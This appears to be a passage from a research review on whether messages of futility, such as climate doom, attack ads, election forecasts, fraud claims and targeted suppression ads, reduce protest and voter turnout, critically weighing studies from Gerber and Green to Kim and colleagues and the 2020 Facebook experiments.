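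The assumption about causation has some support. Some studies allowed causal conclusions because researchers manipulated efficacy or measured it before the action, and their average correlation was the same as in the rest (0.36). But results ranged from about zero to 0.80, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular campaign. Efficacy also predicted action less well among groups with a long-standing disadvantage, such as ethnic minorities (0.25), than among people facing a particular event or decision (0.39). Identity predicted action equally well in both cases. This casts doubt on the idea that oppressed groups are the easiest to discourage by talk of futility, since many of their members may be acting out of loyalty and not because they expect to win soon.

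A message that convinced people their protest was futile would also leave their anger and loyalty intact. In the model that fitted the data best, injustice, efficacy and identity each contributed independently. To stop a protest by argument alone, a sender would have to weaken more than the hope of success, which may be why so much discouraging material also attacks the group's leaders or its unity.

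Group efficacy also differs from the power of one vote, so telling people the odds that a single ballot will decide an election need not weaken their belief that their side can win if its supporters vote.

### What climate doom does to people

In the largest experiment relevant to hopeless messages, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*) tested 11 short climate change interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotion. Others, for example, had people write a letter to a member of a future generation or made climate change seem closer in place and time. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

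The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort. To measure effort, they let participants search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The doom messages increased sharing more than any other intervention, to 12.1% above the control group. They had less effect on belief. The most effective intervention for belief, making climate change seem closer, raised it by only 2.3 points out of 100. The doom messages reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change, and people who read them planted fewer trees than the control group.

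Vlasceanu and colleagues mention learned helplessness as one possible reason for the last result. Someone who has just read about a planetary catastrophe may feel that planting a few trees is pointless. But participants also planted fewer trees after writing to a future generation or reading an appeal to work together, neither of which seems likely to cause despair. These interventions and the doom messages were among those that took longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other interventions now appeared to increase tree planting. The task also could not measure any extra effort by the most motivated participants, because about half of all participants completed all eight pages.

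Later work makes the helplessness explanation look weaker. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, a follow-up that used the tree-planting task, found that making climate change feel closer made people more willing to exert effort, although the same approach had reduced tree planting in the 63-country experiment. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found that six messages shifted several attitudes among Americans by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations. It seems hard to get people to do something that takes effort or money with a short message of any mood, so a doom message that fails to do so has not necessarily discouraged anyone from acting.

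*Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) measured despair more directly. Its 1,542 American participants read a paragraph that compared climate change to a cliff edge or a minefield, and some versions also mentioned what humans can do. The researchers counted an answer as "doomist" if it combined a strong sense of urgency with little faith that society would solve the problem or that the respondent's own actions mattered. Neither metaphor promoted doomism. When the paragraph mentioned what humans can do, both metaphors made a solution seem more feasible without making the problem seem less urgent. The experiment measured only perceptions, so it cannot show whether anyone would have acted differently.

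A message can frighten people about a problem without telling them that nothing can be done about it. The doom messages in the 63-country experiment described consequences, which a reader could take as a reason to act. *I have no future* (2025) argues that doomism, meaning the belief that it is already too late, produces a despair that undermines action. That may be right, but the experiments above are not good evidence for it, because the two that used alarming language did not test how telling people outright that action is futile affects what they do.

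### Hirschman's futility thesis, and when it is true

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of two centuries of arguments against reform, the economist Albert Hirschman calls the argument that action is useless the "futility thesis". It holds that attempts to change society will fail because its deeper structure stays the same whatever happens on the surface. For example, when European countries were extending the vote, the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite would go on ruling regardless.

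Hirschman distinguished the claim that action is useless from the "perversity thesis", which holds that a reform worsens what it was meant to improve. People often use both arguments against the same proposal, although the two are hard to reconcile, because an action that makes things worse has had an effect.

Arguing that action is useless flatters the speaker, who appears to see through what fools others. The claim is also hard to refute, because a defender can dismiss any change as superficial. A useful reply is to ask what would count as a real change. If the speaker can't name anything, the claim is no longer a prediction that evidence could test.

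An argument that action is useless can still be correct. It is correct when the outcome would be the same with or without the action, and sometimes that is plainly the case. A complaint sent after the legal deadline will achieve nothing, and neither will a petition to an office that has no power over the matter. Telling people this helps them, especially if it comes with advice on where to go instead.

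Most disputed claims that action is useless are true for some actions or goals and false for others. One extra marcher will not change a government's mind, but 100,000 might. A candidate may be certain to lose, but the size of the defeat can still affect whether the party contests the seat next time. Success is also not always all or nothing. An election has a winner and a loser, but every fraction of a degree of warming adds to the risk. Even if it is too late to prevent serious climate change, limiting it can still be well worth the effort.

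Some claims that action is useless come true because people believe them. Suppose a strike needs 60 of a firm's 100 workers, and 70 would join if they expected it to succeed. If a message convinces 15 of those 70 that the strike will fail, only 55 walk out and it fails. The strike would have succeeded without the message, but its failure will later look like proof that the message was right.

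## Experiments on messages and turnout

A discouraging message can make itself come true if it keeps enough people at home. The most reliable way to measure this effect in elections is to send the message to randomly chosen voters and compare their verified turnout with that of voters who got no message. Gerber and Green (2017), in a review of such work for the *Handbook of Field Experiments*, credit Harold Gosnell with the first field experiments in political science, in the 1920s. Gosnell studied what gets people to vote, as has nearly everyone who has used the method on turnout since then.

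In the best-known of these experiments, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) mailed letters to about 80,000 households before a Michigan primary in August 2006 and left about 100,000 others alone. The most forceful letter listed whether the recipients and their neighbours had voted in recent elections, and promised an updated list after the primary. Turnout was 37.8% among people who got this letter and 29.7% among those who got no letter, a difference of 8.1 percentage points. A milder letter appealing only to civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 points. According to *Social pressure and voter turnout*, a set of notes on the experiment, the mailings cost about $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for door-to-door canvassing, but many people who got the most forceful letter phoned to complain.

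An eight-point effect on turnout is exceptional for a piece of mail, so a discouraging message that lowered turnout by one or two points would have about as large an effect as many ordinary efforts to raise it.

### Attack advertisements

The longest-running argument about demobilization concerns negative advertising. In *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?* (1994), Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues placed a campaign advertisement in a news broadcast and varied its tone, keeping the pictures and sound as similar as possible. Negative advertisements lowered viewers' intentions to vote by 5% and weakened their sense of political efficacy. They then compared the 1992 US Senate elections and found lower turnout where the campaigns had been more negative.

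Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996) developed the argument further in *Going Negative*. They wrote that television was dividing Americans into loyal partisans, whom advertising brings back to their usual party, and independents, whom it drives into apathy. On this view, attack ads are a practical way to shrink the electorate.

The finding has had a mixed history. FORRT's *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, but the original team carried it out. Other researchers reanalysed the same Senate elections, and many more ran new studies. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 111 studies, including 57 tests of whether negative campaigning affects turnout. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, adjusted for sample size and unreliable measurement.

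| Outcome | Findings | Average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended turnout | 21 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Actual turnout | 36 | +0.03 | 0.01 |
| Political efficacy | 21 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |

Lau and colleagues concluded that there is no reliable evidence that negative campaigning lowers turnout. They also considered the small rise in actual turnout too slight to matter, but this is less convincing. Where half of people vote, a rise of 0.03 standard deviations is about 1.5 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. Efficacy fell by a similar amount without any fall in voting, which is evidence against assuming that a message that weakens efficacy must also keep people at home.

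An average effect near zero could also hide opposite effects on different people. Lau and colleagues could compare partisans with independents in nine studies. The results leaned towards the pattern in *Going Negative*, in which attacks raise turnout among partisans and lower it among independents, but they fell just short of statistical significance, even on a lenient one-sided test.

Krupnikov (2011), in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, argued that researchers had reached conflicting results because they ignored timing. An attack can help undecided people choose a candidate. Negativity should demobilize only people who have already chosen a candidate and then hear bad things about that candidate, because they may lose the will to vote without wanting to vote for anyone else. In a follow-up, *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout*, Krupnikov combined observational data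 with experiments and again found that exposure mobilized people at some times and demobilized them at others.

The 1994 experiment could not have revealed this because it compared tone, not whether viewers had already made up their minds. Krupnikov's account also fits the calculus of voting, because a late attack on a voter's own candidate reduces the benefit the voter expects from that candidate winning.

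*Disentangling Ad Tone Effects on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice* (2023) used a statistical model of television advertising and votes in the US presidential elections from 2000 to 2016, and found that negative advertising raised turnout among a candidate's supporters. This is consistent with Krupnikov's findings. An attack late in the campaign could bring out the attacker's supporters and keep some of the target's at home. Both effects would help the attacker, but they would roughly cancel out in total turnout, so a study that measured only the total would miss them.

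The split between partisans and independents is still an open question. *Who Turns Out When Campaigns Turn Negative?*, an April 2026 conference paper, describes a survey experiment on this question conducted during the 2025 race for governor of Virginia.

Attack advertising is a poor test of persuasion towards inaction. Most attackers want to win votes as well as discourage them, and an advertisement that makes an opponent look dangerous gives people a reason to vote against that opponent. Messages that target a single belief about voting are a better test.

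### "People like you don't vote"

Many people follow what others do, so telling them that turnout is low may make abstaining seem normal. In Gerber and Rogers (2009), *Descriptive Social Norms and Motivation to Vote*, registered voters in California and New Jersey received phone calls that emphasised either high or low turnout in their state. Those who heard about high turnout were 3.5 percentage points more likely to say they were certain to vote than those who heard about low turnout. This comparison cannot show whether the high-turnout call encouraged people or the low-turnout call discouraged them, and it measured only what people said they would do.

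Voto Latino, a civic group that encourages young Latinos to vote, later answered part of the question by accident when it mailed postcards in Colorado in the last days of the 2008 presidential campaign. *When Reports Depress Rather Than Inspire* (Keane and Nickerson, 2017) describes the plan as a gentler version of the Michigan letters, meant to shame young people a little by contrasting their intentions with their voting record. The group chose registered Latinos aged 18 to 34 who seemed unlikely to vote, assigned households at random, and measured verified turnout.

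| Information on the postcard | People | Turnout | Difference from no postcard (pp) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No postcard | 27,605 | 22.5% | – | – |
| 90% planned to vote | 7,839 | 22.2% | −0.3 | 0.62 |
| 90% planned to vote; only 20% of young Latinos voted in 2006 | 7,823 | 21.3% | −1.2 | 0.03 |
| Both of these facts; older Latinos voted at about twice that rate | 7,858 | 21.9% | −0.5 | 0.34 |

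The postcard with the 20% figure lowered turnout by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.3. Keane and Nickerson note that leaflets raise turnout by about the same amount in congressional elections. The experiment took place during an exciting presidential race in which both parties were courting Latino voters.

This is some of the best direct evidence that a short, factual message can keep people from voting, but it is fragile. Testing three postcards gave three chances for one to look harmful by luck, and a p-value of 0.03 would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for that. The fairest comparison is between the first and second postcards, which differed only in the 20% figure. The gap between them is 0.9 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

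The effect came almost entirely from people aged 25 and over, whose turnout fell by 2.6 percentage points, while turnout among under-25s hardly changed. Keane and Nickerson suggest that the older group may have been more likely to receive the mail because they move house less often. Age was the third characteristic they checked, after sex and past voting, so this difference needs to be tested in a new experiment.

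### Decided races and close ones

The most dramatic result on telling people that a race is over comes from France. Voters in some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had already revealed the likely winner, until a reform changed the timing. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) cites research by Morton and colleagues that used the reform to estimate that turnout was 12 percentage points lower when the exit polls came first. That is larger than the effect of the Michigan letters, but one reform in a few territories is a weak basis for a general figure. Studies of American television networks that called elections before polls closed on the West Coast have generally found small effects.

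A forecast is a weaker claim, that one side will probably win. Westwood and colleagues studied forecasts that give a percentage chance of victory, as many news sites did for Hillary Clinton in 2016. In their first experiment, 4,151 people read about an invented Senate race. When the forecast gave people's preferred candidate 55% of the vote, they expected the candidate to get 56.5% on average. When it gave the candidate an 87% chance of winning, calculated from the same imaginary polls, they expected 64.6% of the vote, a landslide. But about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever kind of forecast they saw.

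To test what people do rather than what they say, Westwood and colleagues designed a game in which voting cost money. They gave each of 1,171 players $15 and put them on one of two teams. In each of five rounds, players could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning, both of which the researchers had set at random.

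Players voted less as the odds moved away from even. At 20 points from even odds, such as a 70% chance of winning, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points, it fell by 6.9 percentage points (3.6 to 10.2). The researchers found no sign that it mattered whether the forecast favoured the player's own team.

Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the projected vote share on voting, but this is fairly weak evidence that there was none. Voting fell by an estimated 0.13 points for each point the projected share moved away from 50, close to the 0.17 points estimated for the chance of winning. The projected shares ranged only from 40% to 60%, so there was little variation with which to measure their effect.

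The game also differs from an election in ways that probably make the effect larger. The result was worth $4 to each player, the difference between winning $2 and losing $2, so paying $1 to vote made financial sense only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above one in four. That chance is far smaller in a large election, and the game had no equivalent of a sense of duty to vote.

The paper caused an argument before it appeared in print. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said it shouldn't have been published. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, thought Silver was wrong about the evidence, but he was unsure whether forecasts could swing an election. Gelman compared the paper with work by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who had also found that people take a high chance of winning to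 mean a big lead. In the discussion below the post, Urminsky reported no significant effect on voting intentions across four studies with 854 people (p = 0.13), though a sample of that size could easily miss an effect of a few points.

Urminsky also argued that forecasts giving a percentage chance of winning pose a limited danger, even if they reduce turnout. They mislead people only a little in close races and badly in lopsided ones, where a few abstentions will not change who wins. The exception is a race that forecasters wrongly believe to be lopsided, as many did in 2016.

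Telling people that a race is close should have the opposite effect to telling them it is decided. Researchers can test the effect of saying a race is close on real voters because nobody objects to raising turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people different real polls before the 2010 elections for US state governors, only some of which suggested a close race. The polls changed people's beliefs but not their turnout. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between how close people thought a race was and whether they voted. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how far the polls really changed people's beliefs.

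Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They criticise some earlier experiments for comparing a message about closeness with a message about something else, so that any difference might come from the wording. How voters receive the message may also matter. Westwood and colleagues point out that closeness messages have raised turnout when delivered by phone but not by postcard, which people may throw away unread.

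One interpretation of these results is that people respond much more to certainty about who will win than to differences in how close the race is. A voter who learns that a six-point race is really a two-point race is still unsure who will win, while an exit poll removes most of the doubt. If that is right, someone who wants to keep people at home would have to convince them that the result is settled, which is hard to do in a competitive election.

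### Claims that the election is rigged

A voter who thinks officials will throw away honest ballots or outnumber them with fraudulent ones has reason to think voting is useless, however close the race. After Donald Trump lost Georgia in November 2020, he and his allies claimed without evidence that fraud had cost him the state. Two months later, two runoffs in Georgia decided which party controlled the US Senate.

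Fraga, Peskowitz and Szewczyk (2025), in *Can Elite Allegations of Election Fraud Demobilize Supporters?*, found that turnout among Trump supporters fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to other voters. Voting records don't show what people think of Trump, so the researchers estimated this from voters' demographics, using surveys that recorded both. Turnout also fell more in precincts where Trump was popular. The decline was smaller in Georgia's 2022 runoff, and the researchers describe the effects as modest and short-lived.

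Even a modest effect could have mattered. According to PsyPost's *Trump's election fraud allegations linked to temporary decline in voter turnout*, the data covered over 7.6 million registered voters. If half of them were Trump supporters, the 1.7-point gap is about 65,000 people. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, won one of the two seats by about 55,000 votes. The 65,000 figure is a plausible upper limit, because it assumes that the fraud claims caused the whole gap by keeping Trump supporters at home.

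In *Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout*, Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) matched 45,431 Twitter users to Georgia's voter records and identified those who had liked or shared posts about the fraud claims. After accounting for past voting, party and general Twitter activity, they found that users who promoted the claims were slightly less likely to vote in the runoffs than similar users who promoted neither the claims nor posts against them. Users who promoted posts against the claims were more likely to vote.

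The second of these findings makes the first study harder to interpret. If the claims made Trump's opponents angry enough to vote, his supporters' turnout would fall relative to everyone else's even if none of them stayed at home. Trump was also not on the ballot, and some of his supporters may have had little interest in other Republicans. Green and colleagues consider whether losing the presidency was enough to dishearten Republicans, but note that the loss in 2008 does not seem to have had that effect. After Barack Obama's victory that year, the Republican candidate in Georgia's Senate runoff won by almost 15 points, after leading by only three in the first round.

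The Georgia studies therefore suggest, but do not prove, that claims of rigging can discourage people who believe them from voting. Trump and his allies were presumably not trying to lower their own side's turnout. A hostile sender who spread the same story among an opponent's supporters might have more or less effect, since those supporters would have less reason to trust the source.

### Why researchers don't try to lower turnout

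None of these researchers set out to stop people from voting in a real election. Keane and Nickerson write that they would not have sent a message that lowered turnout if they had known its effect. Green and colleagues say it would be unethical to expose randomly chosen people to fraud claims that might reduce their turnout and faith in elections.

The objection is strong. Most harm in a psychology experiment is brief, and researchers can explain the deception afterwards, but nobody can restore a lost vote once the polls have closed. If the race is close, the experiment may also affect everyone who lives under the winner, and none of them agreed to take part. The Colorado postcard prevented about 94 votes, if the estimate is right. Lowering turnout from 50% to 48% in a group of 9,900, the size needed to detect such a fall, would mean about 200 fewer votes.

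Researchers have drawn criticism even for experiments that weren't meant to discourage anyone. In October 2014, political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth mailed a flyer to about 100,000 people in Montana, where fewer than 400,000 voted that year. It placed candidates for the state supreme court, who run without party labels, on a scale from liberal to conservative beside Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. The researchers wanted to learn whether this information would encourage people to vote in these contests. But the flyer carried the state seal, which made it look official. Critics accused the universities of interfering in a judicial election, and both universities apologised.

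The Montana dispute was more about deception and partisanship than turnout, but it showed that an experiment on voters is also an intervention in an election. Researchers who proposed sending discouraging messages would face the same complaints, and they could not claim to be helping people take part.

One argument for running experiments that discourage people from voting is that campaigns already do this, without ethics review or published results, and defenders would benefit from knowing which messages work. A researcher could choose a race so lopsided that a few hundred votes would not change the winner. This would address the harm to the public but not to the people who were discouraged from voting, and the results might not apply to races that voters care more about.

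Because of this restriction, most of the evidence is indirect, and its errors probably run in different directions. The averages for negative campaigning suggest that studies of intentions can even get the sign of an effect wrong, since intended turnout falls slightly while actual turnout rises slightly. Games like the one about forecasts probably exaggerate the effect, because they remove duty and habit. Accidents like the Colorado postcard provide data on real votes, but they may understate how much a determined sender could discourage voting, because the people who wrote the message were trying to encourage it.

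Campaigns that backfire may also go unreported, because the organisations that pay for them have little reason to announce it. Voto Latino, however, had agreed in advance that the results could be published whatever they were.

Researchers could get better evidence without discouraging anyone from voting. If they learn before election day that someone else is sending discouraging messages, they could send a correction or an encouragement to vote to a randomly chosen part of the audience, then compare that group's verified turnout with that of the rest. This would show how much turnout can be recovered, but not how much the original messages reduced it.

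## Online advertising aimed at lowering turnout

Researchers won't try to lower turnout in a real election, but others did in the 2016 US presidential race, and they left enough evidence to study. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the boycott advertisement, ran one effort. Donald Trump's campaign ran another, according to one of its officials.

### The Russian agency's Black audience

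The boycott advertisement came at the end of a long effort to win the attention of Black Americans. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agency had targeted no other group of Americans more, according to Roll Call's *African Americans top targets of 2016 Russian info warfare, Senate panel finds* (2019). According to the committee's report, as cited in WABE's *Senate Report*, more than 66% of the agency's Facebook content contained a term related to race, and users engaged 11.2 million times with Blacktivist, one of its Facebook pages.

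Much of the early material had nothing to do with voting. Kim analysed about 3,500 of the agency's advertisements and found pages that first promoted Black art, media and history, and later attacked Clinton or discouraged voting while targeting the same interests. The agency also advertised 234 events, such as rallies and counter-rallies, and aimed 205 of them at non-white liberals or likely Clinton voters. Kim reasons that an agency that only wanted to divide Americans would have targeted both political extremes about equally.

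That is good evidence of lopsided targeting, but it doesn't establish that the purpose was always to lower turnout. One of Kim's examples of turnout suppression has a creation date of 15 November, a week after the election, so it cannot have kept anyone from voting in it. The boycott messages themselves are better evidence of the purpose. DW's *Russian troll farm targeted black US voters* (2018) reports that a team from Oxford University and the firm Graphika also concluded that the agency tried to depress Black turnout. This evidence of intent doesn't show whether anyone stayed at home as a result.

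### "Three major voter suppression operations"

Twelve days before the 2016 election, Bloomberg Businessweek quoted an unnamed senior Trump campaign official as saying the campaign had "three major voter suppression operations under way". The Week's *Trump senior official says campaign is actively trying to 'suppress' voters* reproduces the passage, which lists three groups that Clinton needed to win by a wide margin.

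The Trump campaign's message to idealistic white liberals was about Hillary Clinton's leaked emails and her support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. Its message to young women was about women who said that Bill Clinton had sexually assaulted them and that Hillary Clinton had harassed or threatened them. Its message to African Americans was about her suggestion in 1996 that some Black men were "super predators", which the campaign hoped would keep infrequent Black voters at home, particularly in Florida. The campaign began placing spots on selected African American radio stations on 24 October, according to Political Wire's *How Trump Is Actively Trying to Suppress the Vote* (2016).

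Mother Jones' *The Trump Campaign Is Not Engaged in Voter Suppression* (2016) rejected the official's label. Election Law Blog quotes a news report that Republicans outside the campaign were anxious about the phrase "voter suppression" because it suggests aggressive attempts to keep people away from polling places. The objection to the label had some merit, since all three messages attacked Clinton and campaigns routinely attack their opponents. But if the Bloomberg account is right, the effort aimed at infrequent Black voters was persuasion towards inaction, because the campaign wanted to keep them at home rather than win their votes.

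The public evidence for all this is thin, consisting mainly of one anonymous official's account. The official's campaign was behind in the polls, so the official may have wanted to make its strategy sound formidable. New Statesman's *Could the Tories use Facebook to suppress voter turnout?* (2017) reported that Black users saw clips of the "super predators" remark on Facebook. The same article noted that only the chosen audience sees a targeted advertisement, which made it hard for outsiders to check how many the campaign had bought or who had seen them.

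### Recording advertisements from the other end

Kim and colleagues recorded the advertisements people saw on their own screens. The survey firm GfK recruited about 13,500 people who agreed to use EScope, a tool that works like an ad-blocker but copies advertisements to a research server. EScope ran for six weeks, from 28 September 2016 to election day. Of these people, 10,441 also completed a survey about their background, party and preferred candidates.

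After the election, GfK and TargetSmart, a company that compiles voter files, looked up the participants in state voting records. They accepted a match only if every identifying detail was the same. Someone with no matching record may have abstained or voted under a slightly different name or address, so the researchers used a statistical model to fill in the missing cases. The turnout figures are therefore partly estimates, although overall turnout in the sample was close to the national rate.

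To find suppression advertisements, the team built a dictionary of terms from known Russian examples and had people check the results. They counted 59,771 advertisements of four types: boycott calls, deception (such as the false voting instructions that led prosecutors to charge a Florida man), third-party promotion and attacks on the recipient's usual candidate. The Russian agency was only one of the sponsors, none of which had reported their campaign activity to the Federal Election Commission or the tax authorities. Boycott calls were the most common type, according to *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, Barncard's article from the lead researcher's university.

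In closely contested states, non-white people received about four times as many advertisements aimed at lowering turnout as white people did. The pattern was strongest in counties where most residents belonged to racial minorities. After the researchers adjusted for income, education and party, the result for this combination of race and place was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

People who saw suppression advertisements differed from people who did not, so a raw comparison of their turnout would be misleading. The researchers adjusted for this with entropy balancing, which gives some unexposed people more weight than others to make the two groups similar. For example, if 40% of exposed people are non-white but only 20% of unexposed people are, the shares match when each unexposed non-white person counts twice and each unexposed white person counts as three-quarters of a person.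 The researchers balanced 35 characteristics at once, including party, ideology, candidate preference and past voting, while keeping the weights as even as possible.

After balancing, turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen at least one suppression advertisement and 67.75% among those who had seen none, a gap of 1.86 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 3.2). A stricter method that compared only people identical on all 35 characteristics gave a gap of 5.7 points, but it excluded everyone without an exact match.

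The estimates were much larger for the groups that received the most advertisements.

| Group | Estimated change in turnout after exposure (pp) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.9 |
| People in battleground states | −5.8 |
| Non-white people in battleground states | −7.5 |
| Non-white people in minority counties | −15.0 |
| Non-white people in minority counties of battleground states | −17.3 |

### Who is the right comparison?

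Nobody assigned these advertisements at random. Kim and colleagues correctly argue that exposure was free of one common bias, because people see an advertisement when someone targets them and not because they choose to. But an advertiser who wants to discourage voting will look for people who already seem disaffected, and those people are more likely to stay at home whether or not they see the advertisement. Balancing removes this bias only to the extent that the 35 characteristics capture it. They are a strong set, but a survey taken when people installed the tool could not record a Sanders supporter's growing disgust with Clinton in late October, while Facebook's data might have reflected it.

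The researchers anticipated this objection and calculated that a hidden difference between the groups would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. They also checked whether exposure in 2016 predicted turnout in 2012, which it could not have caused, and found that it did not. This second check helps rule out permanent differences between the groups, but it can't detect disaffection that was new in 2016.

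A more specific problem is that the unexposed group mixed people who had seen other political advertisements with people who had seen none. When Kim and colleagues compared the exposed people with each kind separately, neither difference in turnout was statistically significant. Exposed people did vote less than those who saw other political advertisements, so the sample may simply have been too small for that comparison. The comparison with people who saw no political advertisements casts more doubt on the finding, because if these two groups really vote at about the same rate, the suppression advertisements may have had no effect. The main gap would then come from ordinary political advertising, or from the kind of people who receive it.

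Kim and colleagues reply that people who saw no political advertisements differed from the exposed group in their personal characteristics and where they lived. But balancing is supposed to remove such differences, and if it could not do so here, it is less trustworthy in the main comparison. They also report that ordinary political advertisements were associated with higher turnout, and take this as a sign that suppression advertisements work differently. They may, but the same pattern would appear if ordinary campaigns aimed their advertisements at people who were already likely to vote.

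The main estimate also pools all four kinds of advertisement, although promoting a third party or attacking a voter's usual candidate does not necessarily discourage voting. This makes the estimate even harder to interpret as an effect of discouragement. It could also understate the effect of the boycott messages if only those discouraged voting.

### The very large estimates

A fall of 17.3 points would be remarkable for advertisements that people could scroll past. The most forceful letter in the Michigan experiment raised turnout by 8.1 points. In the threshold model of turnout, that letter shifted people's willingness to vote by about 0.22 standard deviations. Lowering turnout from 50% to 33% would take a shift about twice as large.

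Kim and colleagues expect targeted messages to work better than broadcast ones, and they cite experiments in which targeting by issue made political messages 70% more persuasive. But a 70% increase would raise 1.9 points to only 3.2. To reach 17, the advertisements would have to be unusually well suited to their audience. Kim told Barncard that the advertisements reached communities that already distrusted government and elections, partly because of past obstacles to voting. That distrust could make people more receptive, but it also gives them a reason not to vote that is unrelated to Facebook.

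Small samples may be a more mundane explanation. The researchers acknowledge that some of the subgroup estimates are imprecise. In a small group, only a large estimate can be distinguished from chance, so the estimates that meet this standard tend to be too high.

The study's media brief instead reports that turnout in the targeted group was 14.2 points lower than that of "their counterparts", who were unexposed white people in white-majority counties outside the battleground states. This gap also reflects every other difference between the two groups, so it is not an estimate of the advertisements' effect.

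The two figures are also hard to reconcile with national turnout. If exposure lowered the targeted group's turnout by 17.3 points and left it 14.2 points below that of its counterparts, then without the advertisements the group would have voted at a rate about three points higher than theirs. But nationally, non-white turnout in 2016 was about 12 points lower than white turnout. The two figures may come from differently weighted samples, in which case subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate. Even so, the result suggests that the unexposed people in the targeted group were few or unusual.

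### Where the 4.7 million comes from

Kim and colleagues write that the 1.86-point gap "amounts to approximately 4.7 million fewer votes nationally", and Barncard repeats the vote figure. That estimate is right only if every adult in the country saw a suppression advertisement.

The arithmetic can be checked with a Census estimate of 244,807,000 US residents aged 18 and over in 2016, cited in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). Multiplying that estimate by 1.9% gives about 4.7 million. Kim and colleagues seem to have used the same base for Clinton's lead in the popular vote, which they put at 2%, or 4.9 million votes. The 2% is a share of the votes cast, not of all adults, so her actual lead was about 2.9 million.

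The study had an unexposed group, so not everyone saw the advertisements. The balancing method also estimates the effect on people who were exposed, so the result can't be assumed to hold for everyone else. A better estimate would multiply 1.86% by the number of adults who saw at least one suppression advertisement. The loss would be about 1.1 million votes if a quarter of all adults saw one, and about 460,000 if a tenth did. Either number would still matter in an election in which three states were each decided by less than one percentage point, but both depend on the 1.86-point gap being a real effect.

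The researchers are more cautious elsewhere. The paper's title says only that suppression efforts "likely" decrease turnout, and the researchers call the average effect marginal and warn that observational data from one election can't establish what caused the lower turnout.

### Randomized experiments in 2020

In 2020, Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements in five battleground states, meant to turn people against Donald Trump and towards Joe Biden. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared the turnout of 1,711,547 people whom Acronym tried to reach with that of 287,735 people whom it had randomly excluded from the campaign.

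The participants were people a discouraging message should be able to affect. Acronym chose voters with middling scores for both support for Trump and likelihood of voting, and turnout among them was about 55%. Those it reached saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout (−0.06 percentage points, standard error 0.12). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among Biden leaners (standard error 0.2) and fell by 0.3 points among Trump leaners (standard error 0.3). The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the fall among Trump leaners was not significant by itself. Because party registration was missing for 72% of participants, the researchers divided people by their Trump support. They made this decision after seeing early voting data but before seeing the final turnout figures.

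Much of this campaign attacked the candidate whom Trump leaners would normally support. Kim and colleagues counted such attacks as one of four kinds of suppression advertisement, so the result for Trump leaners is a fairly direct test of that category. Facebook could match only about 60% of the people on Acronym's list to accounts, so the effect on people the advertisements reached was probably closer to −0.5 points. Even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, hundreds of advertisements would have lowered turnout by about 1.5 points, which is less than the average fall that Kim and colleagues estimated for people who had seen at least one suppression advertisement.

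Acronym spent about $2.70 for each person it tried to reach in the experiment, so if it kept 0.3% of Trump leaners at home, each abstention cost about $900. At that rate, the roughly $150,000 that Russian accounts spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016 would have produced fewer than 200 abstentions. Aggarwal and colleagues think it implausible that this spending could have changed turnout enough to alter the election result. Their argument is convincing for the paid advertisements, but the $150,000 excludes the agency's unpaid posts, which also reached many people.

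*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* lists five corrections to the paper, none of which changes a conclusion. The most conspicuous corrects the size of the treatment audience from "1,993,216 million" people to 1,993,216.

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) instead reports an experiment that removed advertisements. Young Mie Kim, the lead author of the 2016 study, also worked on it. For six weeks before the 2020 election, Facebook and Instagram replaced all political advertisements with non-political ones for randomly chosen users. Another random group of Facebook users lost only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted with their own lists of people. The samples included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and Facebook users who kept their political advertisements saw about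 23 a week.

Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout. The researchers also found no significant difference in the effect for Black and Hispanic users, or for people who would otherwise have seen the most political advertising.

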